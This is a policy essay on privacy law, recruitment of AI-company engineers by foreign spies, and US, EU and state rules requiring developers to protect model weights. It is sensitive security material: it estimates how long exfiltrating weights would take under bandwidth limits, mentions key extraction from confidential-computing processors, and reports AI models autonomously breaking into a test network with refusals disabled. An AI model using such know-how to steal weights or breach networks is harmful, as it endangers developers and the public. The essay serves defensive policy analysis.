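American Affairs and Licata disagree about what kind of law would reduce the supply of personal data. American Affairs argues that even a modest federal privacy framework would achieve more than policing data after companies have collected it. The essay criticises bans aimed at named countries because a foreign service can buy through a front company in another country or split a large purchase into many small ones. Many data brokers barely check who their customers are. A front company could also collect data from advertising auctions without winning one, because when an app has space for an advert, an exchange typically sends details about the user to many possible bidders.

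Licata replies that a foreign intelligence service buying 30,000 records doesn't need to get past any one person's privacy settings. Even if everyone had given fully informed consent, the file would still exist and be dangerous.

Licata and American Affairs agree more than they seem to, since both have a low opinion of consent. American Affairs compares the usual opt-in request to a speed bump, because people click "agree" without reading. It never spells out its modest framework, so Licata's objection defeats the framework only if consent is the main part of it.

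Data minimisation rules allow a company to collect only the data it needs. A torch app doesn't need to know where its users are, so a strict rule would stop it from recording their location even if every user had clicked "agree". The app would then have no location history to sell to an advertiser or a front company. This answers most of Licata's objection, because the rule applies to everyone at once, whatever each person chooses.

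Under a minimisation rule, companies would still hold the data they need. A map app has to know where its user is, and a hotel has to know who is staying there. The rule therefore also has to limit what companies do with the data they hold, and somebody has to enforce it. For data that companies hold legitimately, a ban on selling to China adds protection that minimisation doesn't. Strict minimisation seems to work better against a buyer who lies about who they are, and the two laws could easily operate together.

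Licata's objection to consent is also weaker for engineers than for soldiers. He worries about data on a whole population, which can reveal units, bases and supply lines. If a tenth of soldiers deleted their records, the remaining records would reveal nearly as much. But a spy recruiting engineers wants particular people, and an AI company could help its few thousand staff delete their records. If 80% of a company's 3,000 employees did so, the spy could still find records on 600 of them, but those 600 might not include the people with access to the weights.

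### What the SECURE Data Act would do

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026), known as the SECURE Data Act or H.R. 8413, which Republicans introduced in April 2026. It would apply to companies that handle data on more than 200,000 people a year and have revenue of at least $25 million, and to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 people and earn a quarter of their revenue from selling it. It would not cover a small broker with a list of 50,000 technology workers.

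The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale. Companies would need consent to handle sensitive data, including health diagnoses and location data accurate to within 1,750 feet (about 530 metres). Four other parts of the bill matter more for recruitment.

Under the minimisation rule, a company could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose it has disclosed to the consumer. Tying the rule to disclosed purposes weakens it a good deal. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*, explains that a company could set its own limits by writing a broad privacy policy. A weather app might disclose that it collects location "to provide forecasts and share with commercial partners". Sharing would then be a disclosed purpose, and the location data would be necessary for it. The app would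 still need consent, but that means relying on consent, which Licata and American Affairs both distrust.

Citizens Against Government Waste's *House of Representatives Considers Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation* defends the bill by arguing that companies couldn't use data for purposes incompatible with those they disclosed. That is true, but this limit doesn't help much if the disclosed purpose is selling the data. Fitzgerald (2026), of EPIC, told a House hearing that minimisation works only if it limits how much companies can collect and how they can use it, which seems right about this clause.

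Stricter versions exist. Federal bills in 2022 and 2024 would have tied data collection to what a product or service needs, and the 2022 bill passed its House committee by 53 votes to two. Maryland's current law uses a similar test, which ties collection to a product or service the consumer requested. It's hard to see how a data broker could justify most of its collection under that test, since consumers don't request anything from it. Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* (2025) proposed to delete the words that tie collection to a consumer's request.

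The bill would require data brokers to register with the FTC and say what categories of data they sell. They would also have to say whether they check their buyers' credentials, but the bill doesn't require them to check. It counts a company as a broker only if at least half of its revenue comes from selling data on people who aren't its customers or users, so a large company that sells such data as a profitable sideline wouldn't have to register.

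The bill would require companies to have "reasonable" security safeguards suited to the amount and sensitivity of their data. But of the four big data thefts that American officials have blamed on China, this duty would clearly have applied only to Marriott's, because the bill exempts government agencies, health insurers and most of what credit bureaus do. Other federal security rules already applied to Anthem, a health insurer, and Equifax, a credit bureau, when hackers broke in.

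Regulators would have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation, and a company that did so would face no penalty, according to the law firm Hunton's summary of this "notice-and-cure" rule. That may be reasonable for a badly worded privacy notice, but it makes less sense for a broker that has sold engineers' location histories without consent, because the buyer would still have the data after the broker changed its practices.

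Some of the bill's definitions create further gaps. It doesn't protect people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so a contact list of chip designers and their work emails would probably fall outside it. It also doesn't cover information that people have made public. Passing data to a parent company doesn't count as a sale, so opting out of sales wouldn't stop an American subsidiary from sending data to its parent in China. The Data Security Program might stop that transfer if it involved enough data.

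The bill would require companies to say in their privacy notices whether they send data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Paul Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* calls this requirement the first of its kind. The notices could help journalists and regulators, but a business that sells to a front company in another country may not know where the data ends up.

The bill's biggest drawback here may be its effect on state law. States could no longer enforce any law that "relates to" the bill's provisions. The digital-rights group EFF counts 21 state privacy laws that this would override, and warns that it might also remove all 50 states' laws on reporting data breaches. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, think the bill would probably also end state registries of data brokers, including California's, which is the source of the public reports on which brokers deal with foreign adversaries.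 Delaware has just passed a requirement that businesses investigate the third parties who receive personal data (Quinlan, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, 2026). That rule addresses front companies more directly than anything in the federal bill.

The bill has little chance of becoming law. Its subcommittee hearing in June split along party lines. In September an expert told Quinlan that the chance of any comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small". The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Any successor will probably have a stricter minimisation clause and interfere less with state law, though President Trump could veto it.

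### Europe's and California's laws

Europe's comprehensive privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Its minimisation clause looks much like the American one in limiting data to what is necessary for stated purposes. But a company also needs a legal ground, such as consent or a contract, for each purpose it states. The GDPR covers small companies, employers and most public bodies. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the SECURE Data Act as the proposed American alternative to rules of this kind.

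The GDPR may have reduced the trade in Europeans' location data, but it evidently didn't stop it. In 2024, journalists obtained phone-location data from an American broker for the area around an American military base in Germany that reportedly houses nuclear weapons. The American Affairs essay uses the case to show how little service members can do to protect themselves. But the case also counts against the essay's main claim, because the GDPR already applied in Germany and goes well beyond the essay's "modest" framework. An American law enforced against American brokers might do better, since European regulators have trouble policing a broker with no office in Europe.

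California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, takes a narrower approach. Since January 2026, Californians have been able to send a single deletion request to every broker registered with the state. Brokers had to start processing the requests in August and must check for new ones at least every 45 days. The state can fine a broker that ignores a request $200 a day for each person.

This law protects only people who choose to use it, but using it takes much less effort than writing to hundreds of brokers, and many of America's AI engineers live in California. However, a broker can keep public information and some data that other privacy laws regulate. The law also doesn't require an app or hotel to delete what it collected directly from its own customers. An unregistered broker won't receive the deletion request, and deletion can't recover copies that a broker has already sold.

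### What each law would hide about one engineer

Suppose a foreign intelligence service wants to recruit an engineer at an AI company in San Francisco. It wants to know her home town, so that its agent can claim to come from nearby, and when she goes to the gym, so that the agent can meet her there. It also wants to know when she next travels, since she may be easier to approach away from her colleagues.

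| Where the service could learn it | SECURE Data Act | Delete Act | GDPR, if she lived in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home town, from her public profile | Stays open | Stays open | Limits companies that copy profiles, but stays open to a spy who reads hers |
| Gym visits, from a broker's location data | Closed if she refuses consent or opts out of sale | Closed if she requests deletion and the broker is registered | Closed on paper unless the seller has a legal ground, usually her consent |
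| Travel, from a broker that buys booking data | Closed if she opts out of sale | Closed if she requests deletion and the broker is registered | Closed on paper unless the seller has a legal ground |
| Travel, from a hotel's stolen records | Harder to steal, because the hotel must have reasonable security | Stays open | Harder to steal, and the hotel can't keep records indefinitely |
| Any of these, from a colleague | Stays open | Stays open | Stays open in practice |

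Closing one source of information about an employee helps less when the others are likely to reveal the same fact. If the sources are independent, their chances of revealing a fact combine in the same way as the chances of a thief's repeated attempts. For illustration, suppose a data broker has a 60% chance of revealing an employee's home town and the same chance of revealing her gym hours. For a talkative colleague, both chances are 30%. Her public profile has a 70% chance of revealing her home town but only a 10% chance of revealing her gym hours. With all three sources open, a foreign intelligence service has a 92% chance of learning her home town and a 75% chance of learning her gym hours. Without the broker, those chances fall to 79% and 37%.

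Privacy law would therefore do most to hide an employee's routine, which she probably hasn't published, and little to hide her background. A new law can't remove location data that others collected last year, but that data becomes less useful when her routine changes, for example when she switches gyms. Information about her background, such as her home town, stays accurate.

The service could still send someone to follow her. Igor D'iu, the accused Russian agent, allegedly followed Palantir's staff, although brokers sell home addresses for very little. Perhaps he didn't trust bought data, or his handlers hadn't thought of buying it. Following people takes time and requires an agent in the country, whom the FBI can arrest. Someone who buys data from an office in Moscow or Beijing doesn't run that risk. Privacy law could therefore make recruitment slower and more dangerous for the spy even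 if every fact remained discoverable, which may be the best argument for the fourth premise.

None of this evidence measures how often an approach succeeds. Knowing when the engineer goes to the gym might help an agent start a conversation with her, but she would still have to agree to betray her employer. No public data compares well-researched approaches with clumsy ones, so nobody can say how many recruitments a privacy law would prevent. Based on the evidence, I think it would prevent some, but not many, and that the reduction would be smaller for recruiters who offer money or a job.

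### When privacy law protects the spy

Privacy and employment law can also help a spy by limiting how closely companies examine their staff and customers. Government security officials can question job applicants about their finances and relationships and, at some agencies, give them a polygraph test. A private AI company may hold secrets of comparable value, but it has fewer powers to vet the people it hires.

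American law restricts vetting in several ways:

- The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants.
- The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an applicant's written permission before an employer orders a background report. The employer must also show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it.
- Civil-rights law forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a security clearance.
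- Immigration law generally forbids employers to favour citizens over permanent residents and refugees, unless another law or a government contract requires it.

Companies sometimes discriminate illegally by applying other security rules too strictly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department said its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

But these laws still let employers do a good deal of vetting and monitoring. California generally forbids employers to run credit checks on applicants, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which would include many AI engineering jobs. American employers can usually monitor work computers if they tell staff. The SECURE Data Act would exempt data on employees and wouldn't restrict efforts to prevent or investigate security incidents, so it would hardly hinder a company's security team.

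European law is stricter about workplace monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account. The Court held that the Romanian courts should have asked whether the employer had warned him properly and whether something less intrusive would have been enough. In Germany, a company with a works council (an elected body that represents staff) needs its agreement before installing software that can monitor employees' behaviour. This gives employees some protection but slows the company's response to new threats.

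The security argument for closer checks is that many of the known thefts involved insiders, and one hired engineer can do more damage than thousands of data purchases. Intrusive measures can also work. A company that could not search bags would have missed the second recorder in the Alfozan case.

Civil-liberties advocates can reply that spies are rare, so even an accurate screening system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose three of a company's 3,000 employees work for a foreign service, and a monitoring system catches 90% of spies while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It will flag about 60 innocent people and, on average, 2.7 spies, so more than 95% of the people flagged will be innocent. Investigators could still find the system useful, because checking 63 people is easier than checking 3,000, but only if the company treats a flag as a reason to investigate and not as evidence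 of guilt.

A system that treats family in China or frequent trips there as warning signs would probably flag a disproportionate number of innocent Chinese-born engineers, whom American AI companies rely on heavily. For a 2023 paper, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, after years of federal investigations into research ties with China. About six in ten had thought about leaving the United States. An engineer who moves to a Chinese company because of suspicion at home can legally take their experience along. Discrimination law may therefore prevent some losses as well as make some spies harder to catch.

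Monitoring software that flags an employee for sending documents to a foreign agent may also flag a whistleblower for sending them to a regulator or a journalist. Companies can reduce this problem, and collect less personal data, by monitoring access to their most valuable files more closely than employees' messages.

Identity checks on customers involve a similar trade-off. Asking every customer for a passport would make distillation through false accounts more expensive. Since 2025, OpenAI has required identity documents from organisations that want to use some of its models. But relays can pay real people to open accounts, and dissidents and journalists may have good reasons not to identify themselves. Privacy law doesn't generally forbid such checks. Under the GDPR, for example, a company can justify them as fraud prevention if it collects no more data than it needs.

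The documents can then be stolen too. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a company that handled its customer support. Staff vetting carries the same risk. The clearest example is the theft of personnel files in 2015, since the government had collected much of that information to keep spies out. An AI company that questioned its engineers about their debts and relatives abroad would create a similar but smaller target. The SECURE Data Act wouldn't require the company to protect the answers, because the act exempts data on employees.

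## Laws that require AI developers to protect their models

An AI developer can obey every general data-security law and still leave its model weights exposed, because those laws protect personal data. California's main data-security statute requires businesses to take reasonable care of personal information, and the GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data. Every American state has a breach-reporting law, but a theft triggers it only if the thief gets information about people. The Data Security Program's security requirements also protect Americans' personal data.

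A developer could encrypt its customers' chats and let only 20 employees read them, but keep its newest model in a folder that 1,500 researchers can copy. If a spy copied the model and ignored the chats, these laws wouldn't require the developer to notify anyone, and a privacy regulator would have no reason to fine it. The developer might lose trade-secret protection for neglecting its security, but that would mainly help the thief.

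Securities law covers model weights indirectly. Under a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, regardless of what was stolen. The rule applies to Google, Meta and, since November 2026, Anthropic. But each company decides which incidents matter to investors, and the rule doesn't require any particular level of security.

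Newer laws on advanced AI explicitly mention model weights. They can require a developer to publish how it protects its weights, report a theft, or meet some standard of security. A duty to publish or report can be useful, but a developer with poor security can comply with it.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as a disclosure law.

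SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes. If a developer promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights and then lets engineers copy them alone, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It would be much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise of "industry-standard security". The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, although customers and investors may press for specifics.

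The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a serious risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, in certain kinds of incident. A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. So the law addresses the harm a thief might do with a dangerous model much more than the risk that theft will help China catch up in AI.

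The duty to report theft is narrower still. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign service copied a model and secretly used it for research, it would cause neither, so the developer would not have to report the theft. If the access did cause death or injury, the developer would have 15 days to tell the state's emergency office.

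The whistleblower protection may be the most useful part for weight security. It covers employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and for this purpose the definition of those incidents also includes thefts that cause loss of property. A security engineer who believes the company is ignoring its own framework can tell the attorney general, and the company can't lawfully punish the engineer for it. Outsiders can rarely see whether a developer follows its security rules, so the state may depend on such employees to report violations.

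The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, designed with sophisticated attackers in mind, before they began to train a large model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 passed the next year without SB 1047's pre-training requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

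The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies California's wording on weights, except that developers must describe their practices "in detail". Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. An earlier Senate text would have required developers to report theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final version requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury, as in California.

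New York's AI safety act requires developers to implement whatever cybersecurity they have described, but it doesn't specify how good that cybersecurity has to be. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* overstates this requirement when it says that developers must "implement cybersecurity to prevent model theft".

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of the act and can write rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, says these could include additional reporting or publication requirements. The department already has a detailed cybersecurity regulation for banks and insurers, which requires measures such as multi-factor authentication and regular penetration tests, but the legislature would probably have to give it clearer authority before it wrote a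 security standard for model weights.

### Europe's "adequate" protection

The European Union's law goes further, at least as written. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's preamble mentions model theft and suggests securing algorithms and servers as well as weights. American laws on AI security mostly name only the weights, although a stolen research method may be worth more than weights to a country with a strong AI industry.

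"Adequate" is vague, so the EU published the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which explains one way to comply. Under its security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer that signs up must set a "security goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the developer expects. The chapter lists measures such as encrypting weights, limiting who can access them and having outsiders test the defences. The developer must also report a serious breach involving its weights within five days, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

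CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter is voluntary. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code in 2025, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still provide adequate protection, but can try to show by other means that it has done so.

The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission is scheduled to begin enforcing them on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in turnover, that would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

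It is unclear whether "adequate" protection includes stopping an intelligence service. A spy agency is surely an expected attacker for a leading American developer. But regulators are unlikely to demand protection that nobody knows how to provide, and the code's minimum list of attackers includes only criminals and insiders.

### Bills in Congress

The most ambitious federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It would fix the weakness in the state laws' reporting rules by making "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" reportable even if no injury resulted. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that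 a theft had happened. This duty would apply to anyone who trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, regardless of revenue.

Failing to report would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A company that hid a theft for a month after the deadline could owe about $30 million. Companies would find that harder to dismiss than a single $1 million fine, though it is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

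Larger developers would also have to publish a framework, follow it and pay for an independent audit each year. The biggest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their measures were good enough. The measures would pass if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, so a very useful model might pass with fairly weak security.

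One clause of the bill could turn the duty to publish a framework into a duty to meet a security standard. It would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set "minimum requirements" for the frameworks and review them every year. These requirements must cover the security of model weights. Under a narrow reading, the Under Secretary might require only that each framework have a chapter on security, while a broader reading would let the Under Secretary specify what the security must achieve. The bill's text doesn't settle which reading is correct, and developers would probably challenge the broader one in court.

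Officials would also receive the frameworks without the redactions developers had made for security reasons. That would improve oversight, but one government office would then hold a description of how every leading American developer protects its models. Hackers stole the government's own personnel files in a breach disclosed in 2015, so Congress would need to worry about how that office protected the frameworks.

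The other two bills rely on the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly. The bill would require the NSA to write guidance on protecting weights and other parts of advanced AI systems, after visiting facilities and interviewing experts. Only the NSA would have a new duty, since developers could ignore the guidance.

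Senator Mark Warner's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would have a board develop best practices for cybersecurity and for judging risks from staff. Companies could voluntarily report security incidents. The NSA would also run a trial program for at least three years to share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the federal government. Jensen Huang says nobody warned him about Alice Huang. A program like this might make such warnings more routine, although the bill focuses on threats to the supply chains of models that the government buys.

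Warner's bill does impose some firm duties. A developer would have to register a frontier model with the National Institute of Standards and Technology before releasing it. It would also have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. That could increase the risk of theft if it meant handing over a copy, since there would be one more to steal. The NSA is probably better at keeping secrets than most companies, but Edward Snowden took a huge number of its documents in 2013, and in 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish the agency's hacking tools. Having the NSA test the model on the developer's own machines would avoid most of this added risk.

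| Law or bill | Publish | Report theft of weights | Reach a standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Only after death or injury, within 15 days | Only the developer's own | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Yes, in detail | Only after death or injury, within 72 hours | Only the developer's own | In force from January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Partly | Yes, within five days under the code | "Adequate" protection | In force |
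| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours | Its own, plus possible federal minimums | Bill |
| AI Security Readiness Act | No | No | Voluntary NSA guidance | Bill |
| Warner's bill | No | Voluntary | Voluntary best practices | Bill |

The bills are unlikely to pass this year. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed only one as enacted by mid-June, and that law deals with sexual images published without consent. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that don't pass will lapse in January 2027.

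The FRONTIER Act also has a political problem largely unrelated to security. It would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. When the same sponsors released a longer draft in June, civil society groups and Democrats attacked it for overriding state law, while Republicans said regulation could hurt innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That draft would also have required Congress's auditors to examine how well developers protect their weights.

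### RAND's five security levels

None of these laws specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop. The usual scale for this comes from RAND's 2024 study of model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
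| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how determined a state attacker they are meant to stop. China's intelligence services have many targets and give most of them limited attention. If Beijing committed a billion dollars and hundreds of its best people to stealing one model, SL4 would probably not be enough. SL5 is meant to stop most operations of that kind, but not all of them.

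Basic security means keeping fewer copies of the weights, on fewer machines, and letting fewer people access them. Most researchers don't need the file itself, so they can query the model through a narrow, closely monitored interface. Developers can also require two people to approve anything unusual, and can vet staff within the limits of employment law.

Limiting how much data can leave a building exploits the size of the file. If the weights take up *S* gigabytes, the building may send out *R* gigabytes a day, and a thief can hide in a fraction *f* of that traffic, the theft takes

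*S* ÷ (*f* × *R*) days.

A data centre that holds a 2,000-gigabyte model might send out 40 gigabytes of text a day, roughly 10 billion tokens. A thief who could hide in 1% of that traffic would need 5,000 days, or almost 14 years, to copy out the model. If the thief could compress the model to a quarter of its size, the theft would take about three and a half years, and the model would be mostly obsolete by then.

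The bandwidth limit works less well for a popular service. If the developer ran the same model in ten such buildings, a thief who got into all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and have the compressed copy in about four months. That is one reason RAND wanted fewer copies. Bandwidth limits also do little to protect research secrets, which can be very compact.

Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but the computer normally has to decrypt the file to use it, and an intruder can then read it from memory. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, after checking that the right software is running. Even the data centre's administrators shouldn't be able to see inside that area. But in October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from processors with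 this kind of protection, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, so guards and locked cages are still important.

At SL5 the developer would keep the weights on a physically isolated network, inspect devices that enter the building and consider whether a supplier had tampered with the chips. RAND judged in 2024 that this level was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of its cost. Since 2025 the SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has made some progress on designs that would let developers move to SL5 when they need to.

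### How well defended developers say they are

Developers' own statements suggest that they have been aiming for security that would not stop a determined state. Anthropic said the security measures it added in May 2025, which included limits on outgoing data, should stop most criminals, but it did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or state programs that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and up to about SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the future and don't show what level the company has reached.

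European guidance points to a similar level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the EU code. The draft sets "at least RAND SL3" as the goal for an imaginary developer, with stronger security for riskier models. A developer that reached SL3 would have a decent defence against the insiders in known court cases, unless someone with much greater resources was helping those insiders.

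RAND described its attackers by their staff and budgets, and AI is changing how much a given budget can buy. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network had no planted weaknesses. As recently as April, no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network.

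The test was easier for the models in some respects. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally make them refuse. A company network is also easier to enter than an isolated system that stores model weights. Still, work that once needed a skilled team can now cost less than a cheap laptop. A criminal gang today may be able to get past defences that would have stopped a similar gang in 2024.

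AI is also helping defenders. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof shows that the software can't fail in a particular way. People could already write these proofs, but the work was very slow. Verifying the core of one small operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

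The proofs cover particular properties under stated conditions. For example, some show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A developer might eventually guard its weights with software backed by many such proofs, which would remove many of the flaws attackers usually exploit. That software wouldn't stop a bribed engineer who has permission to open the weights file. Many of the 38 attack routes RAND listed don't need a software bug, so better software would probably push intelligence services towards insiders and physical access.

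It's hard to say whether attackers or developers gain more. New defences take time to install, and developers run a lot of old software, so attackers may have the advantage for a while. But developers have early access to their own best models and can use them to look for security flaws before anyone else does.

### What companies do without being told

Developers have been spending more on security without waiting for Congress to act. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November, which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices to separate sensitive work. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building where even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that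 involve watching its own staff.

AI developers had started some of this before the spying cases of late 2026. In August 2025, OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, a former FBI official, as its head of corporate security, and Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on its board. The largest developers have also been warning employees about honey traps and other approaches.

These measures are reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how well they work. OpenAI has different access rules for its private and public meeting rooms, but someone left a recorder in an executive conference room, and staff took two days to find it.

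The most candid public statement about the threat is in a document that securities law requires. Before listing its shares, Anthropic said in an SEC filing that people had tried to get jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more attempts. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees after hiring. A company selling shares can be sued for hiding a serious risk, so it has a strong reason to be frank.

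The White House can encourage such work without a new statute. But a presidential memorandum, such as NSPM-11 of June 2026, instructs federal agencies and can't by itself oblige a private developer to protect its weights.

Government contracts have more force, because a company that wants the work has to accept the terms. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to prepare a security framework for AI that contractors supply, and the framework must address theft among other risks. Most leading American developers want military or intelligence business, so the framework could apply to them sooner than any of the bills, though a developer could avoid it by not seeking that business.

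### Whether a law could demand SL4 or SL5

A law requiring SL5 today would probably force developers to either break it or stop building leading models. RAND said that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and no developer has announced reaching it since. SL4 is more realistic, but it would be a big step for companies that have said their security is meant to stop criminals.

The largest developers can probably afford SL4. If it cost $200 million a year, an invented but not unreasonable figure, that would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's computing bill at its recent rate of nearly $10 billion a quarter. For a developer that only just met the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years, it would be about 60% of the yearly AI budget. Guards and isolated networks cost nearly as much for a small model as for a large one, so a uniform standard would favour the companies that are already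 ahead. Exempting small firms would avoid this problem, but they can also train models worth stealing.

Slower research may be the bigger drawback. Researchers work faster when they can open any model, copy it and try things. If strict security slowed a developer by 10%, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose one successful theft would wipe out the whole American lead over China, about seven months. The extra security would then save more progress than it lost, on average, if it cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 7, or about 17 percentage points.

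That calculation leaves out the danger that someone will use a stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons, which is what the state laws address. Including that danger would lower the threshold at which strict security is worthwhile. However, a stolen copy goes out of date, so one theft might erase the lead for only a few months. The answer depends heavily on how likely theft is now, and the public evidence is too thin for a good estimate.

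A company also can't reach SL5 alone. It doesn't know which of its suppliers a foreign service has compromised, and it can't run the kind of background investigations that the government runs on government staff. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement and gave SL5 as an example of something one company can't promise by itself. A mandate would therefore have to require the government to help by providing intelligence and perhaps cleared staff or secure sites.

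American nuclear law is a useful precedent. Power plants must be able to defend themselves against a specified kind of attacker, and the regulator tests them with mock attacks. They don't have to protect themselves against an attack by a foreign government, because that is the state's job. Lawmakers could similarly require AI developers to reach SL3 or SL4 and make the government responsible for any protection needed beyond that. The comparison is imperfect because foreign armies rarely attack American power plants, while foreign spies regularly approach AI companies.

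The best argument for a mandate is that a developer suffers only part of the harm from a theft. Its competitors also lose some of their lead, and the public faces any danger the stolen model poses. A company that slows its research to prevent theft may fall behind one that doesn't. Google DeepMind says in its framework that whether it adopts some protections may depend on whether other developers do the same. A law that applied to all developers would remove that excuse, at least within the United States.

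Opponents can answer that developers already have billions of dollars at stake, and that rules tend to produce paperwork. South Korea's experience is a partial test of this. Its law on industrial technology requires holders of "national core technology", which includes advanced memory chips, to take protective measures such as controlling who enters sensitive areas. Samsung still lost memory technology to CXMT through insiders, though the law may have prevented other thefts.

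A written standard can also become outdated. If Congress had listed the right measures in 2024, the list would not have accounted for attackers that can break into a company network for $168. A law would stay useful longer if it named the attacker to be stopped and let an agency set the measures and revise them every year. The agency could then hire outsiders to attack each developer and see how far they got. It would learn more from these tests than from a framework on a website.

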